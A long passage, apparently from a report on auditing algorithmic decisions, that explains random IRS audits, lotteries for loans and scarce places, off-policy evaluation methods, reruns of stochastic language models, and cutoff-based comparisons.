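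GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) reports that the sample fell from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to between 12,500 and 14,200 a year from 2007 to 2015. It was down to 1,500 for 2020 and rose to 4,000 for 2021. IRS officials told GAO that smaller samples make the estimates less certain, especially for particular groups. The sample used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, but has included fewer than 500 since it was redesigned.

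An average face-to-face audit costs the IRS $6,418, compared with $564 for an audit by mail, according to figures cited by Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025). At the face-to-face average, 4,000 random audits a year would cost about $26 million. The actual cost would probably be higher, because research audits are unusually thorough. They also use examiners who could otherwise do ordinary audits. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* reports that new audits of individuals fell by 30 percent that year, when the IRS lost many staff.

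Outside researchers have used the random audits to examine the IRS's selection methods. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it doesn't collect data on race. The result is a range because the researchers inferred race from names and neighborhoods. They used nearly 72,000 random audits to test whether a different selection rule would reduce the gap.

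Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate other rules for people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit. Under a rule that targeted all unpaid tax, the IRS would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants. It would have audited them more often under a rule that targeted only overclaimed credits, which is closer to its stated aim. The disparity therefore came largely from a policy choice about which errors to pursue. Only about 2 percent of the returns audited for tax year 2014 were in the random program, so a small share of randomized cases can be very useful to an auditor.

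The recorded outcome can be wrong even when cases are selected at random. Examiners miss some unpaid tax, and the IRS's statistical correction for this nearly doubles its estimate of what individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. GAO found that the IRS had not investigated why so much goes undetected.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used the program's data to compare ways of choosing audits. In the simulation, which covered 2006 to 2014, each method chose 600 returns a year from a pool of more than 10,000. The risk-weighted lottery gave returns with higher predicted underpayment a higher chance of selection. The table shows the total tax found, how far each method's estimates of average underpayment were from the truth on average (bias), how much those estimates varied between runs (spread), and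 the share of audits that found less than $200.

| How the algorithm chose audits | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Prediction plus uncertainty bonus | $42.4 million | 15.3% | 9.4% | 38.6% |
| One tenth at random, the rest by prediction | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Risk-weighted lottery | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
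| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

All the methods except purely random selection found similar amounts of tax, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Adding some randomness therefore cost little revenue here, and it greatly reduced bias. The risk-weighted lottery had almost no bias, but its estimates varied so much that a single one could easily be wrong by a third. Purely random selection gave steadier estimates, but more than half of its audits were of people who owed little or nothing.

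The uncertainty bonus was a poor way to learn. It led to more audits of people with high incomes without finding more unpaid tax. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the algorithm couldn't distinguish returns it had too little data on from returns that are inherently hard to predict. More audits would help with the first kind but might not help much with the second.

The IRS now uses AI to draw its research sample. For tax year 2021, models grouped returns by how much the IRS might learn from them about unfamiliar errors, and the IRS then chose 1,500 by a lottery in which every return had some chance of selection. It chose another 2,500 because the models predicted a large change in tax. The combination is sensible, but GAO found that the IRS had stopped using the old method before evaluating the new one. In its technical documents, the IRS told analysts to split the data before running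 the models but did not explain how. It had also set no targets for judging whether the new method worked. The IRS agreed to finish the documentation and write an evaluation plan.

### Loans to applicants a lender would refuse

Some lenders approve a few applicants below their usual cutoff to find out whether they would repay. The cost is mainly money, which makes it easier to calculate than the cost of a mistaken release. Suppose a bank refuses 20,000 applicants a year and chooses 200 of them at random for loans of $5,000. Thirty percent default, costing the bank $3,000 each, and the others earn it $500 each:

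net cost = (60 × $3,000) − (140 × $500) = $110,000

In return, the bank learns that about 30 percent of the people it refuses would default, with a margin of error of about 6 points. It could reduce the cost by offering smaller loans, but people who repay $500 might not repay $5,000. No one loses a loan because of the lottery, but a borrower who defaults may be left with debt and a damaged credit record, so the bank should exclude applicants from the lottery if they clearly couldn't afford the payments.

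### Lotteries for scarce places

Courts and lenders would use a lottery mainly to learn something. For scarce goods, the argument from fairness is stronger, and Broome's view also covers people with unequal claims. Those with stronger claims should have a better chance, but a strong claim should not completely override a weaker one. Jain and colleagues therefore propose a weighted lottery in which

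chance of being drawn next = own claim / sum of all remaining claims

In a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims, three people with claims of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a single place have chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The idea is attractive when claims are nearly equal, as when one patient has a 51 percent chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has 49. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it can be very unfair. If the patients' chances of surviving were 99 and 1 percent, the lottery would sometimes give the kidney to the patient it could hardly help.

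Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery, which decides the strongest and weakest claims in the ordinary way and the rest at random. They tried it on 2003 data about unemployed people in Switzerland, imagining a program with places for a quarter of them, meant for those who would otherwise stay out of work for at least a year. When the places went to the people with the highest predicted risk, about 63 percent went to people in that group. The partial lottery gave half the places to the top eighth and drew the rest at random from the next quarter, which reduced that share by only about 0.8 percentage points. The reduction was small partly because the models' rankings were only moderately better than choosing at random, which would have given about 44 percent of the places to people in that group.

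Hedden and Raghavan raise the possibility that only the final result matters morally. A lottery for 500 places leaves as many people without a place as a ranking does. They don't rely on this view, because many philosophers think that chances matter to fairness. They also point out that a single algorithm can include a lottery, so a belief in fair chances isn't a reason to keep many different algorithms. Kathleen Creel, a coauthor of the partial lottery proposal, gives a related reason for individual firms to randomize. As Hedden and Raghavan describe her argument, people whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject such a system if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer of them.

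Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice, because a court must judge each defendant separately, not in competition with others. Anyone who proposes a bail lottery therefore has to justify it by what the court would learn from it.

### Consent, reasons and lasting harm

Supporters of a lottery can reply that models already decide close cases arbitrarily. The two admissions models used the same method and the same kinds of facts, yet most applicants would have received a different score if the university had included another year of records. A defendant whose score falls just past the cutoff may be in jail for a similarly arbitrary reason. A lottery at least makes the arbitrariness visible and gives everyone in the band the same chance.

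A fixed rule still has advantages for the people it affects. It gives the same decision to anyone with the same file, and someone who finds an error in the file can ask for a new decision. A person who loses a coin flip can challenge only the score that put them in the band. Bias in the model may also affect who falls in the band. If the model overstates a group's risk, fewer people in that group will be on the low-risk side of the band.

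The law may forbid a lottery in some cases, as it did for the Michigan judge who was censured for tossing a coin. An agency that publishes a lottery rule in advance is in a stronger position than a judge who improvises, but a statute may already settle the close cases. When the evidence for and against a US veteran's claim is about equal, the law gives the veteran the benefit of the doubt, so VA could not flip a coin. Lotteries fit better where officials have discretion, such as when choosing whom to audit.

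The duty to give reasons raises a similar problem. US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. If a bank flipped a coin for everyone near its cutoff, the true reason for some refusals would be that the applicant lost the coin flip, and a regulator might not accept that. A lottery that only approves extra applicants avoids this problem, because everyone it leaves refused would have been refused anyway and the ordinary reasons still apply.

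Consent is also simpler when the lottery can only help. Few people facing jail would refuse a chance of release, but many would object to a coin flip that might jail them. US rules on human research exempt many government studies of public benefit programs, so an agency may not legally need consent. It can still announce the lottery, explain it to the people in the band and let them opt out, although the results will then apply only to those who stay in.

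But a release-only lottery shifts some of the risk to the people a defendant might harm, who can't consent. The court can reduce this risk by excluding cases with signs of violence. In child protection, neither decision is safe enough for a lottery to favor, because removing a child from home can do lasting damage and so can leaving the child in danger. Deciding by coin flip would be very hard to justify, and an agency would do better to randomize access to a tool, as in the trial with social workers.

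Whoever runs a lottery can also compensate the people it burdens. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) describes people selected for random tax audits as "guinea pigs" who may have to pay for professional help even if they did nothing wrong. It recommends paying those whose audits find no error, and considering whether to waive any extra tax and penalties for the rest, except in cases of fraud. A waiver might make people more open with examiners, which would improve the data.

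Congress considered compensation in 1995, when a House committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for people in an earlier version of the program. The proposal failed, and the IRS came under pressure to end the random audits instead. It could not update its selection formulas for about a decade. According to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, during those years the IRS probably collected less from its audits and audited more people who had paid what they owed.

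## Estimating the results of a rule that was never used

A court that has decided some cases by lottery can use the records to test other rules, including rules it has never applied. This method, called off-policy evaluation, uses records made under one rule to estimate how another would have performed ("policy" is the machine-learning word for a decision rule). It works only where the old rule left the decision partly to chance.

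Suppose, as in the earlier example, the court flipped a coin to decide whether to release each of the 1,000 defendants closest to its model's cutoff. A vendor then offers a new model that would release a different 500 of them and change no other decisions. The coin flips already released about 250 of those 500. If 50 of those 250 committed misconduct, the court can double that count, because each defendant had a one-in-two chance of release, and estimate that the new model would have led to about 100 cases of misconduct, with a margin of error of about 25. The court can evaluate a third model the same way without flipping any more coins.

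### Three estimates from the same records

The calculation above is a simple case of inverse propensity weighting:

estimated result = (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / p(aᵢ|xᵢ)

For case i, xᵢ is the file, aᵢ is the decision the person got and yᵢ is the outcome. The propensity p is the chance that the old rule gave that decision, and π is the chance that the new rule would give it. If the new rule is deterministic, π is 1 when it would make the same decision and 0 otherwise. The auditor therefore ignores records where the new rule would have decided differently and gives each of the others a weight of 1/p. For example, if the new rule would release someone who had a 1 in 10 chance of release under the old rule, that person's record has a 1 in 10 chance of being used and a weight of 10, so it counts once on average.

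Now take 1,000 other defendants, and suppose the court wants to know how many would commit misconduct if it released them all. Its present rule released 900 of them outright and gave each of the other 100 a 1 in 10 chance. Ten of the 100 went free. Misconduct followed in 135 of the 900 cases and in 4 of the 10, so the estimate is

(135 × 1 + 4 × 10) / 1,000 = 17.5 percent

This estimate is unbiased if the recorded chances are right and everyone had some chance of release, but its variance is high. If 3 of the 10 had committed misconduct, the estimate would have been 16.5 percent, and if 5 had, it would have been 18.5 percent. One person's conduct therefore moves the estimate for 1,000 people by one percentage point.

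The direct method uses no weights. The auditor trains a model on the recorded outcomes and averages its predictions for the decisions the new rule would make:

estimated result = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) ŷ(xᵢ, a)

Here ŷ is the predicted outcome. Suppose the model predicts 135 cases of misconduct among the 900 and 25 among the 100, or 16 percent overall. These predictions barely change when one person behaves differently, so the variance is low. But the court needs the model to be right about the 100, and it learned almost entirely from the 900. More records of the 900 won't correct any errors it makes about the 100.

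The doubly robust estimate starts from the predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

estimated result = (1/n) Σ [ŷ(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ(yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ, aᵢ))]

The term ŷ(xᵢ, π) is the prediction for case i under the new rule. Suppose the ten people who went free happened to have slightly worse files than the other 90, and the model predicted 3 cases of misconduct among them, but there were 4. The prediction was 1 too low, and each of the ten people represents ten, so the auditor adds 10 cases to the predicted 160 and gets 17 percent. Simple weighting gave 17.5 percent because it treated the ten as typical of the hundred.

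Statisticians had long used such estimators for incomplete data when *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) applied them to decision rules. They are called doubly robust because the bias disappears if either the propensities or the predictions are right. If both are wrong, the errors multiply. Suppose 35 percent of the 100 would commit misconduct but the model predicts 25 percent, and their recorded chance of release was 12.5 percent when the true chance was 10. For this group, the direct method would be 10 points too low, and simple weighting would be 7 points too low on average. The doubly robust estimate would be only 2 points too low, because the propensity error leaves a fifth of the model's 10-point error uncorrected.

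The combination usually has less variance than simple weighting, since the weights multiply only the model's errors. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026) points out that the weights are still as large as before. Even a perfect forecast of 35 percent leaves each person's conduct uncertain, and the weight of 10 magnifies that uncertainty.

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, tested the three methods on nine public datasets in which the right answer for every case was known. For each case, they picked one option at random and kept only the result for that option. They repeated this process 500 times. The direct method had a large bias. Weighting and the doubly robust method had none, and the doubly robust method was the more accurate of the two. The conditions suited weighting, because every option had the same chance of being picked and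 the researchers knew that chance exactly.

### When a few records carry the estimate

The court in the example has 910 usable records, but they are worth fewer than 910 equal ones. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

Nine hundred records have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 10, so

(900 + 100)² / (900 × 1² + 10 × 10²) = 1,000,000 / 1,900 ≈ 526

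The heavy weights on ten people's records make the data more than 40 percent less informative. The margin of error is nearly 4 points, compared with about 2.5 for 910 equally weighted records. The loss is greater when the chance of release is smaller. In the earlier lottery, which gave 3,000 defendants a 1 in 100 chance of release, the 7,000 people released in the ordinary way each had a weight of 1, and the 30 released by lottery each had a weight of 100. Those 7,030 records have an effective sample size of about 326.

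Auditors often cap the weights to make the estimate steadier. In the example, a cap of 5 would lower the estimate from 17.5 percent to 15.5 percent. It would be steadier only because the ten people would represent 50 defendants instead of 100, leaving the other 50 unrepresented. Another common adjustment is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. This helps when the draw frees 13 people instead of 10, for example, because the weights then add up to 1,030.

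### Cases the old rule never granted

If the court had held no lottery and detained all 100, their propensity for release would be zero and the weight 1/p would be undefined. Software may still print an answer. Simple weighting would give 13.5 percent, as if none of the 100 would commit misconduct. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give 15 percent, as if they were no riskier than the 900. The direct and doubly robust methods would both give 16 percent, because no records exist to correct the model's prediction for the 100. The true figure could be anything from 13.5 to 23.5 percent.

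The effective sample size doesn't show how many of the new rule's decisions the old rule had no chance of making. All 900 usable records have a weight of 1, so it is 900 out of 900. An auditor has to run the new rule on every file and count those decisions before looking at the effective sample size.

Off-policy evaluation therefore lets a court use a lottery to evaluate more rules, but it still requires a lottery. If a coin flip decided cases only in a band near the cutoff, the court can estimate the results of rules that differ from the old one only within that band. If the vendor's model would also release people far outside the band, the court can estimate the model's results within the band but not the rest. A court can test a rule that only detains more people by contraction, which doesn't require a lottery.

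### Recording the chances as they arise

The weights depend on probabilities that are easy to store at the time of the decision and hard to work out later. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a software service that records each decision when it is made and attaches the outcome when it arrives. If staff correct a defendant's file or add a new arrest before the case ends, an auditor who recalculates the propensity from the updated file will get a probability that never applied to the original decision. The log must also keep records of people whose outcomes never arrive, so that an auditor can count them and check whether missing outcomes are more common after one decision than another.

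The recorded chance must be the chance of the decision the person finally got. If a computer gives someone a 10 percent chance of release and a judge then blocks half of those releases at random, the real chance is 5 percent and the right weight is 20. If the judge blocks them because of something outside the file, no weight calculated from the file will be right.

Some systems change the chance of choosing each option as they learn, for instance by choosing an option less often once it starts to look worse. The log must then record the chances that applied at the time of each decision. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (2021) explains that doubly robust estimates are still unbiased if the prediction for each case uses only earlier cases. However, the weights grow as the system abandons an option, so the evidence is weakest for the decisions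 it has stopped making.

An auditor can test the log by comparing the recorded chances of release with the number of defendants released. If 100 defendants each had a recorded chance of 10 percent, about 10 should have gone free. If 20 did, either the recorded chances are wrong or the result was a rare coincidence, since the probability of 20 or more releases is about 1 in 500.

### Choosing whom to help on a fixed budget

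Agencies with a fixed number of places, like the benefit office described earlier, often use a rule that gives the places to the highest-ranked people. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) used five datasets and simulated logs to test how well six off-policy methods estimate the results of such rules.

The quality of the estimates depended mostly on whether the old rule tended to make the decisions the new one would make. Li compared three kinds of old rule, each with the same amount of randomness. When the old rule used the new rule's own scores, the median effective sample size was 56 percent of the records, and simple weighting was off by more than 10 percent in 8 percent of the test settings. When the old rule came from a rival model, the median fell to 42 percent of the records, and errors that large occurred in 13 percent of the settings.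 When it used unrelated scores, the median was 19 percent of the records, and such errors occurred in 32 percent of the settings. An agency planning a lottery should therefore give a reasonable chance to the kinds of people that later rules might select, even if the present rule ranks them low.

The effective sample size predicted these failures fairly well. Li set a warning level on one group of tests and applied it to other groups. In one of those, simple weighting failed in 52 percent of the settings with a warning and in 7 percent of those without. But the warning level did not work reliably on data of a different size. The measure was also much weaker at comparing several new rules on the same log, where it pointed in the right direction only 58 percent of the time. It is therefore more useful to an agency for choosing which log to rely on than for choosing which of several estimates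 to believe.

Losing the true propensities did more harm than anything else Li tried. When Li replaced them with estimates, the failure rate of simple weighting rose from 6.3 percent to between 37 and 63 percent, depending on the estimation method. Doubly robust estimates hardly changed. Poor propensity estimates could also make the effective sample size misleading. Suppose the court in the earlier example had lost its records of the lottery and knew only that it had released 910 of 1,000 people. An auditor who gave all 910 the same weight would get an effective sample size of 910, which looks excellent. But the resulting estimate of 15.3 percent would miss most of the risk in the group of 100. In Li's tests with this kind of crude propensity, the estimates that looked safest by this measure had the largest errors.

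These failure rates are probably near the upper end for estimated propensities, because the simulated old rules were unusually hard to reconstruct. But no decision in the simulations had a chance below 2 percent, so no weight exceeded 50, and real logs can have lower chances and larger weights. The main pattern also held when Li checked it on 11,400 pairs of twins, whose records contain both siblings' outcomes.

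Doubly robust estimates were the safest default overall, but they didn't protect against the bias that comes from building a rule and testing it on the same records. Such a rule will favor people who happened to do well in those records, so its estimated results will be too good. On the two main datasets where this bias was material, it came to 7 and 24 percent of the true value. Training the outcome model on separate records made the bias worse. Building the rule on one part of the data and testing it on another reduced the bias by 58 to 92 percent across eight sets of simulated outcomes.

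A similar bias arises when a court tests many finished rules and adopts the one with the best estimate. If 20 rules are equally good and their estimates have independent errors of about 2 points each, the winner will look nearly 4 points better than it is. The court should confirm the winner's estimate on records it did not use to make the choice.

### When to refuse an answer

An auditor should not give a single figure for a rule that makes decisions the old rule never made. The auditor should instead report the result for the covered cases alone or give a range for all cases. Even a sound estimate can be too imprecise to use. Suppose the court will release the 1,000 defendants only if their misconduct rate is below 18 percent. An estimate of 17.5 percent with a margin of error of nearly 4 points can't show whether the rate is below that limit. The court should decide how much precision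 it needs before it sees the estimate, because afterwards there will be pressure to accept whatever margin the favored rule has.

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, give an example of an estimate that should be refused. They compared five versions of a language-model system on 4,961 prompts, using one version's answers to estimate the quality of the others. Adjusting the weights raised the effective sample size from under 1 percent to over 80 percent, but the weighted estimates still picked the better of two versions only 47 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The first version had rarely written the kind of answer the others typically gave, and adjusting the weights could not supply the missing answers. Zero propensities cause the same problem. It is extreme for free text, because the number of possible answers is enormous, and milder when there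 are only two possible decisions.

One proposal is to check predictions against a small sample of real outcomes under each new version. If the predictions are wrong on average, the evaluator must either recalibrate them or decline to report a figure. In a test of the proposal, this check caught a deliberately unhelpful version whose quality the predictions had overstated. A court could do something similar with a small pilot of the new rule, but the rule would have to be applied to new cases, since rerunning a model on old files produces no new outcomes.

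### Language models that change their answers

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may grant an application on one run and refuse the same application on the next. An agency may therefore be running a small lottery without having planned one. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) shows how to learn from this kind of variation. The paper studies the effects of what chatbots and recommendation systems show people, such as whether a more concrete appeal persuades someone to back a loan, but the reasoning also applies to decisions to grant or refuse applications.

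Suppose a model grants a particular application with probability p, called the propensity, each time it runs. If an auditor reruns the model K times under identical conditions, it will grant the application pK times on average, so the share of grants is an unbiased estimate of p. With 100 reruns and a true p of 30 percent, the estimate will usually fall within 9 percentage points of p.

The weight 1/p is harder to estimate than p. If the true propensity is 20 percent, the weight should be 5. An auditor who is equally likely to estimate 10 or 30 percent is right on average, but the resulting weights are 10 and 3.3, which average 6.7. Athey and colleagues avoid this bias by letting the number of reruns vary. The auditor reruns the case until the model has repeated the person's actual decision r times, and uses T/r as the weight, where T is the number of reruns it took. This works because the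 average wait for something with probability p is

1·p + 2·(1 − p)p + 3·(1 − p)²p + … = 1/p

With p at 20 percent and r set to 5, the auditor needs 25 reruns on average. A case with a propensity near zero could take thousands, so Athey and colleagues drop cases with propensities close to 0 or 1. The result then describes only the cases where the model's decision varies substantially between reruns.

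A single rerun of each of those cases is enough to estimate the average effect of a grant on them. If the model grants an application with probability p, the chance that it grants the application and then refuses it on the rerun is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. People whose applications the model granted and then refused are therefore comparable, apart from chance, with people whose applications it refused and then granted. Only the first run had consequences, so any later difference in outcomes between the two groups is an effect of the grant.

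### When this variation counts as a lottery

The rerun has to repeat the original conditions exactly, including the model version, the instructions, the randomness setting (temperature) and every document the model read. This can easily fail. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that its main runs requested the "latest" version of a model and did not record which version that was. Companies also retire old models. Athey and colleagues note that most providers still offered most of their older versions in 2026, but an agency can be sure of keeping access to a model only if it has its own copy. Otherwise it should do the reruns soon after the decision.

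One person's result must not depend on someone else's case. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) found that when a model rates several items in one batch, its rating of one item can depend on what it said about the previous one. An applicant who follows a very strong one might then get a worse result, and rerunning that application alone would give the wrong propensity. Other variation comes from the computers that run the model. *STALE* (2026) lists the way a service groups requests and differences between its access points among the possible causes. If these change between busy and quiet hours, and different people apply at those hours, rerunning a noon application at midnight does not reproduce the probabilities that applied at noon.

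The ban on repeating a draw applies here too. The decision must also be the only thing that varies. If the model writes a more helpful letter when it grants an application, the comparison measures the combined effect of the grant and the letter.

Athey and colleagues suggest a check on the whole procedure. Among applications that the model grants in about 30 percent of reruns, it should have granted about 30 percent in the original decisions. If it granted 45 percent, something has changed since then.

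A probability that the model reports can't replace the reruns, because it may differ from the propensity. For example, a decision model may return a 60 percent probability that a grant is the right answer. If the agency grants every application above 50 percent, the propensity of this one is close to 1, not 0.6. The probability of the final word is also misleading when a model reasons before it answers. Once its reasoning favors a grant, the model may write "grant" with near certainty, although on another run its reasoning would have favored a refusal. Probabilities calculated for longer texts can be unreliable too. When Landesberg and Narayan compared a system with an exact copy of itself, the weights should have been equal and the effective sample size 100 percent of the records, but it was only 26 percent.

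### How often the answers change

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but does not always remove it. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a model to extract the issues from 50 legal judgments and got different results on a second run, even at zero temperature and with a fixed random seed.

The measurement closest to an official decision is in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), which had models choose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money for people who had complained about financial companies. At zero temperature, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, repeated its earlier decision on identical texts 97.2 percent of the time. Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities instead of text, changed its preferred remedy in 2.5 percent of repeats. Rewording a complaint changed whether the person got money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time, but an auditor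 can't treat differences in wording as random, because people write differently for reasons that may also affect what happens to them.

On other tasks, the share of decisions that change on a rerun varies widely. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), four of five decision models made the same choice both times on all 50 test items, and the fifth did so on 96 percent of them. Fifty items are too few to rule out a change in 5 percent of cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* ran Jev five times on a grading task, and about 3 percent of its verdicts changed at least once. All of these were close calls, with an average probability between 40 and 60 percent. A language model in the same study gave consistent verdicts on only 71 of 82 items. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2 percent of an AI judge's verdicts changed on an identical rerun, but the two systems chosen for the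 comparison were nearly tied.

Even if a model rarely changes its answer on reruns, a large agency can learn from the cases where it does. Suppose a model decides 100,000 applications for training grants a year and changes its answer on 2.8 percent of reruns. Rerunning each application once would find about 2,800 changed answers, roughly 1,400 in each direction. If 49 percent of the people who received a grant but were refused on the rerun have jobs a year later, compared with 43 percent of those who were refused but approved on the rerun, the grants raised employment by about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4. An office with 5,000 applications would find only about 140 such cases, with a margin of about 17 points.

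No one seems to have published a study that uses this variation to measure the effects of official decisions. Such a study would cover only cases that are close calls for the model, and the number of these cases could shrink without notice if a vendor made its model more consistent. With a deliberate random draw, an agency knows the chances of each outcome, can exclude dangerous cases beforehand and doesn't need to keep an old model running.

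## When nothing was randomized: thresholds, overrides and version changes

An auditor often arrives after a model has replaced human deciders everywhere, with no lottery or staged rollout to learn from. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, argue that algorithmic decisions are themselves natural experiments, so the auditor still has plenty of evidence. An algorithm's decisions depend only on its recorded inputs, so once the auditor has accounted for those inputs, nothing else about a person can explain the decision.

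The model decides only from what is in the file, whereas a judge may also react to a threat made in the courtroom. But under a deterministic rule, people with identical files get identical decisions, so controlling for the whole file leaves nobody to compare. The audit therefore depends on finding people whose files are nearly the same but who received opposite decisions.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

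When a model compares a score with a cutoff, people who are nearly alike can get different decisions. Suppose a court's model detains everyone whose predicted risk of misconduct is 25 percent or more. A defendant at 24.9 percent goes home and one at 25.1 percent goes to jail. Economists call a comparison of people just above and just below a cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

Few people fall that close to the line, so the auditor usually takes a wider band and allows for the differences within it. Suppose 1,000 defendants a year have predicted risks between 22 and 28 percent, half on each side of the cutoff. A year later, 45 percent of the released half have jobs, compared with 27 percent of the detained half. Some of that 18-point gap exists because riskier people have worse job prospects anyway. Within each half, employment falls by 1 point for every point of risk. Extending the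 two trends to the cutoff gives 43.5 percent for released people and 28.5 percent for detained people:

effect of release at the cutoff = 43.5 − 28.5 = 15 percentage points

The standard error is about 6.3 points because the auditor also has to estimate the trends. That is twice what it would be if the same 1,000 people were assigned by coin flip, so the court would need four times as many cases for the same precision. The method also assumes that employment would have changed gradually across the cutoff if everyone near it had received the same decision.

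The result describes people at the cutoff. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) interprets it as the effect per person of moving the cutoff slightly. Suppose a benefit office offers training to jobseekers above a certain risk of long unemployment, and training raises earnings by $5,000 for people at the cutoff. If a place costs $4,000, the office should lower the cutoff a little, as long as jobseekers don't change their answers in response. The estimate doesn't support offering training to everyone.

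A cutoff is less helpful on the selection question, because misconduct is recorded only for people on the released side. If 35 percent of defendants with a predicted risk just under a 25 percent cutoff commit misconduct, the model underestimates risk there, and people just over the cutoff are probably about as risky. The records don't show how people far over the cutoff would behave if released.

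### Rules with several conditions

Narita and Yata extended the idea to rules with many inputs. For each real case, the auditor invents many fictional ones with slightly different inputs, runs the rule on all of them, and calculates

approximate propensity = fictional cases granted / all fictional cases

The approximate propensity is 0 or 1 for most people, because small changes to their inputs don't change the decision. It falls in between only for people near the boundary of the rule. The auditor keeps only those people and compares those the rule approved with those it refused at the same approximate propensity. Narita and Yata proved that the data can reveal the effect for a given kind of case only if its approximate propensity stays strictly between 0 and 1 as the changes to the inputs shrink toward zero.

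The auditor has to choose how different the fictional cases may be. In a simulation with 10,000 people and 100 inputs, allowing bigger differences made the estimates steadier but more biased. The simulated company randomized decisions for 1 percent of people and used a deterministic model for the rest. For several choices of the allowed difference, adding people near the model's boundary gave more accurate estimates than using the randomized people alone. Combining a small lottery with a boundary comparison can therefore improve the estimates, provided the effect is similar in both groups.

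The real application concerned pandemic funding for US hospitals. In 2020, the government set aside $10 billion for acute care hospitals that met three conditions. They had to score at least 20.2 percent on a measure of low-income patients, provide at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed, and have a profit margin of 3 percent or less. Because the rule was public, Narita and Yata could use published cost reports to work out which hospitals qualified.

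In a simple comparison, each extra $1 million was associated with 5.58 more COVID-19 inpatients, probably because the money went to hospitals that already had more COVID-19 patients. Near the eligibility boundary, qualifying still brought a hospital about $14 million more on average, but the extra money was no longer associated with more patients. The estimates there ranged from no effect to about four fewer patients per $1 million. Eligible and ineligible hospitals near the boundary also had similar finances and workloads, which supports the comparison.

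The finding held until April 2021, but patient numbers are a narrow measure of success. The money might have kept a hospital solvent or paid its nurses without changing how many patients it admitted. The study also provides little evidence about the hospitals in the most trouble, which were far inside the boundary and may have gained the most.

An average effect along the whole boundary can also hide differences between parts of it. For example, a hospital that barely qualifies on profit may respond differently from one that barely qualifies on unpaid care. *Effect Identification and Unit Categorization in the Multi-Score Regression Discontinuity Design* (2025) studied LED manufacturing and found that the effect of an overall rule generally differed from the effects of its separate conditions.

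Outsiders can use this method only if they can run the rule themselves, as Narita and Yata did on 10,000 fictional variants of each hospital. If a vendor keeps its model secret but the agency saves the scores, an auditor can still compare people just above and below the cutoff. That comparison fails when the model produces only a few distinct scores, as a small decision tree does, because nobody scores close to the cutoff. Fictional variants still work for such a tree if its inputs vary continuously, as income does. It is harder to see how they would work for a language model that reads a whole case file, since there is no obvious way to measure how different two files are.

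### How cutoff comparisons go wrong

Most cases are far from any threshold. *Breaking Ties* (2021) studied an algorithm that assigns students to schools. It estimated that 86,494 applicants had no chance of a place at an A-graded school and another 24,966 had a 100 percent chance. Only about a quarter of all applicants had a chance in between. Some of the schools also used lotteries, so a court model without one would probably have a smaller share of cases in between.

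People who know the threshold may manipulate their figures to qualify. If some families can lower their reported income to get a grant, those just under the limit will include the best advised families, whose children might have done well anyway. *Evaluating the Causal Effect of University Grants on Student Dropout* (2015) studied Italian grants for students whose economic measure was below €15,000, and argues that families would have found it extremely difficult to manipulate that figure. An auditor can check for manipulation by counting the applicants on each side of the limit. If 300 are just under it and only 150 are just over it, some have probably changed their figures. Publishing a rule helps outside auditors, but it also makes manipulation easier.

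*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) examines a subtler problem, which arises when software recalculates a score many times. Hospital early warning scores combine a patient's vital signs and alert staff when they reach a threshold. A patient's highest score shows whether they ever triggered an alert, but an auditor who classifies patients by it will underestimate the alert's benefit, because treatment can stop the score from rising further. Suppose the threshold is 7, and a patient who would have climbed to 9 gets treatment at 7 and recovers. Another patient peaks at 6 without any alert. Their highest scores are close, although the first patient was in much greater danger. Using each patient's first score avoids this, but some who start below the threshold will trigger an alert later, which weakens the comparison.

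Other things may also change at the same threshold. If a "high risk" label leads to both detention and a tougher prosecutor, the comparison measures the combined effect of both.

### When officials overrule the model

Overrides supply some of the missing outcomes, because they give people a decision that the model would not have given them. But they also reintroduce the hidden reasons that Narita and Yata's argument excludes. A judge may release a high-scoring defendant because his employer came to court to vouch for him. If he behaves well, that is weak evidence about how others with the same score would behave if released.

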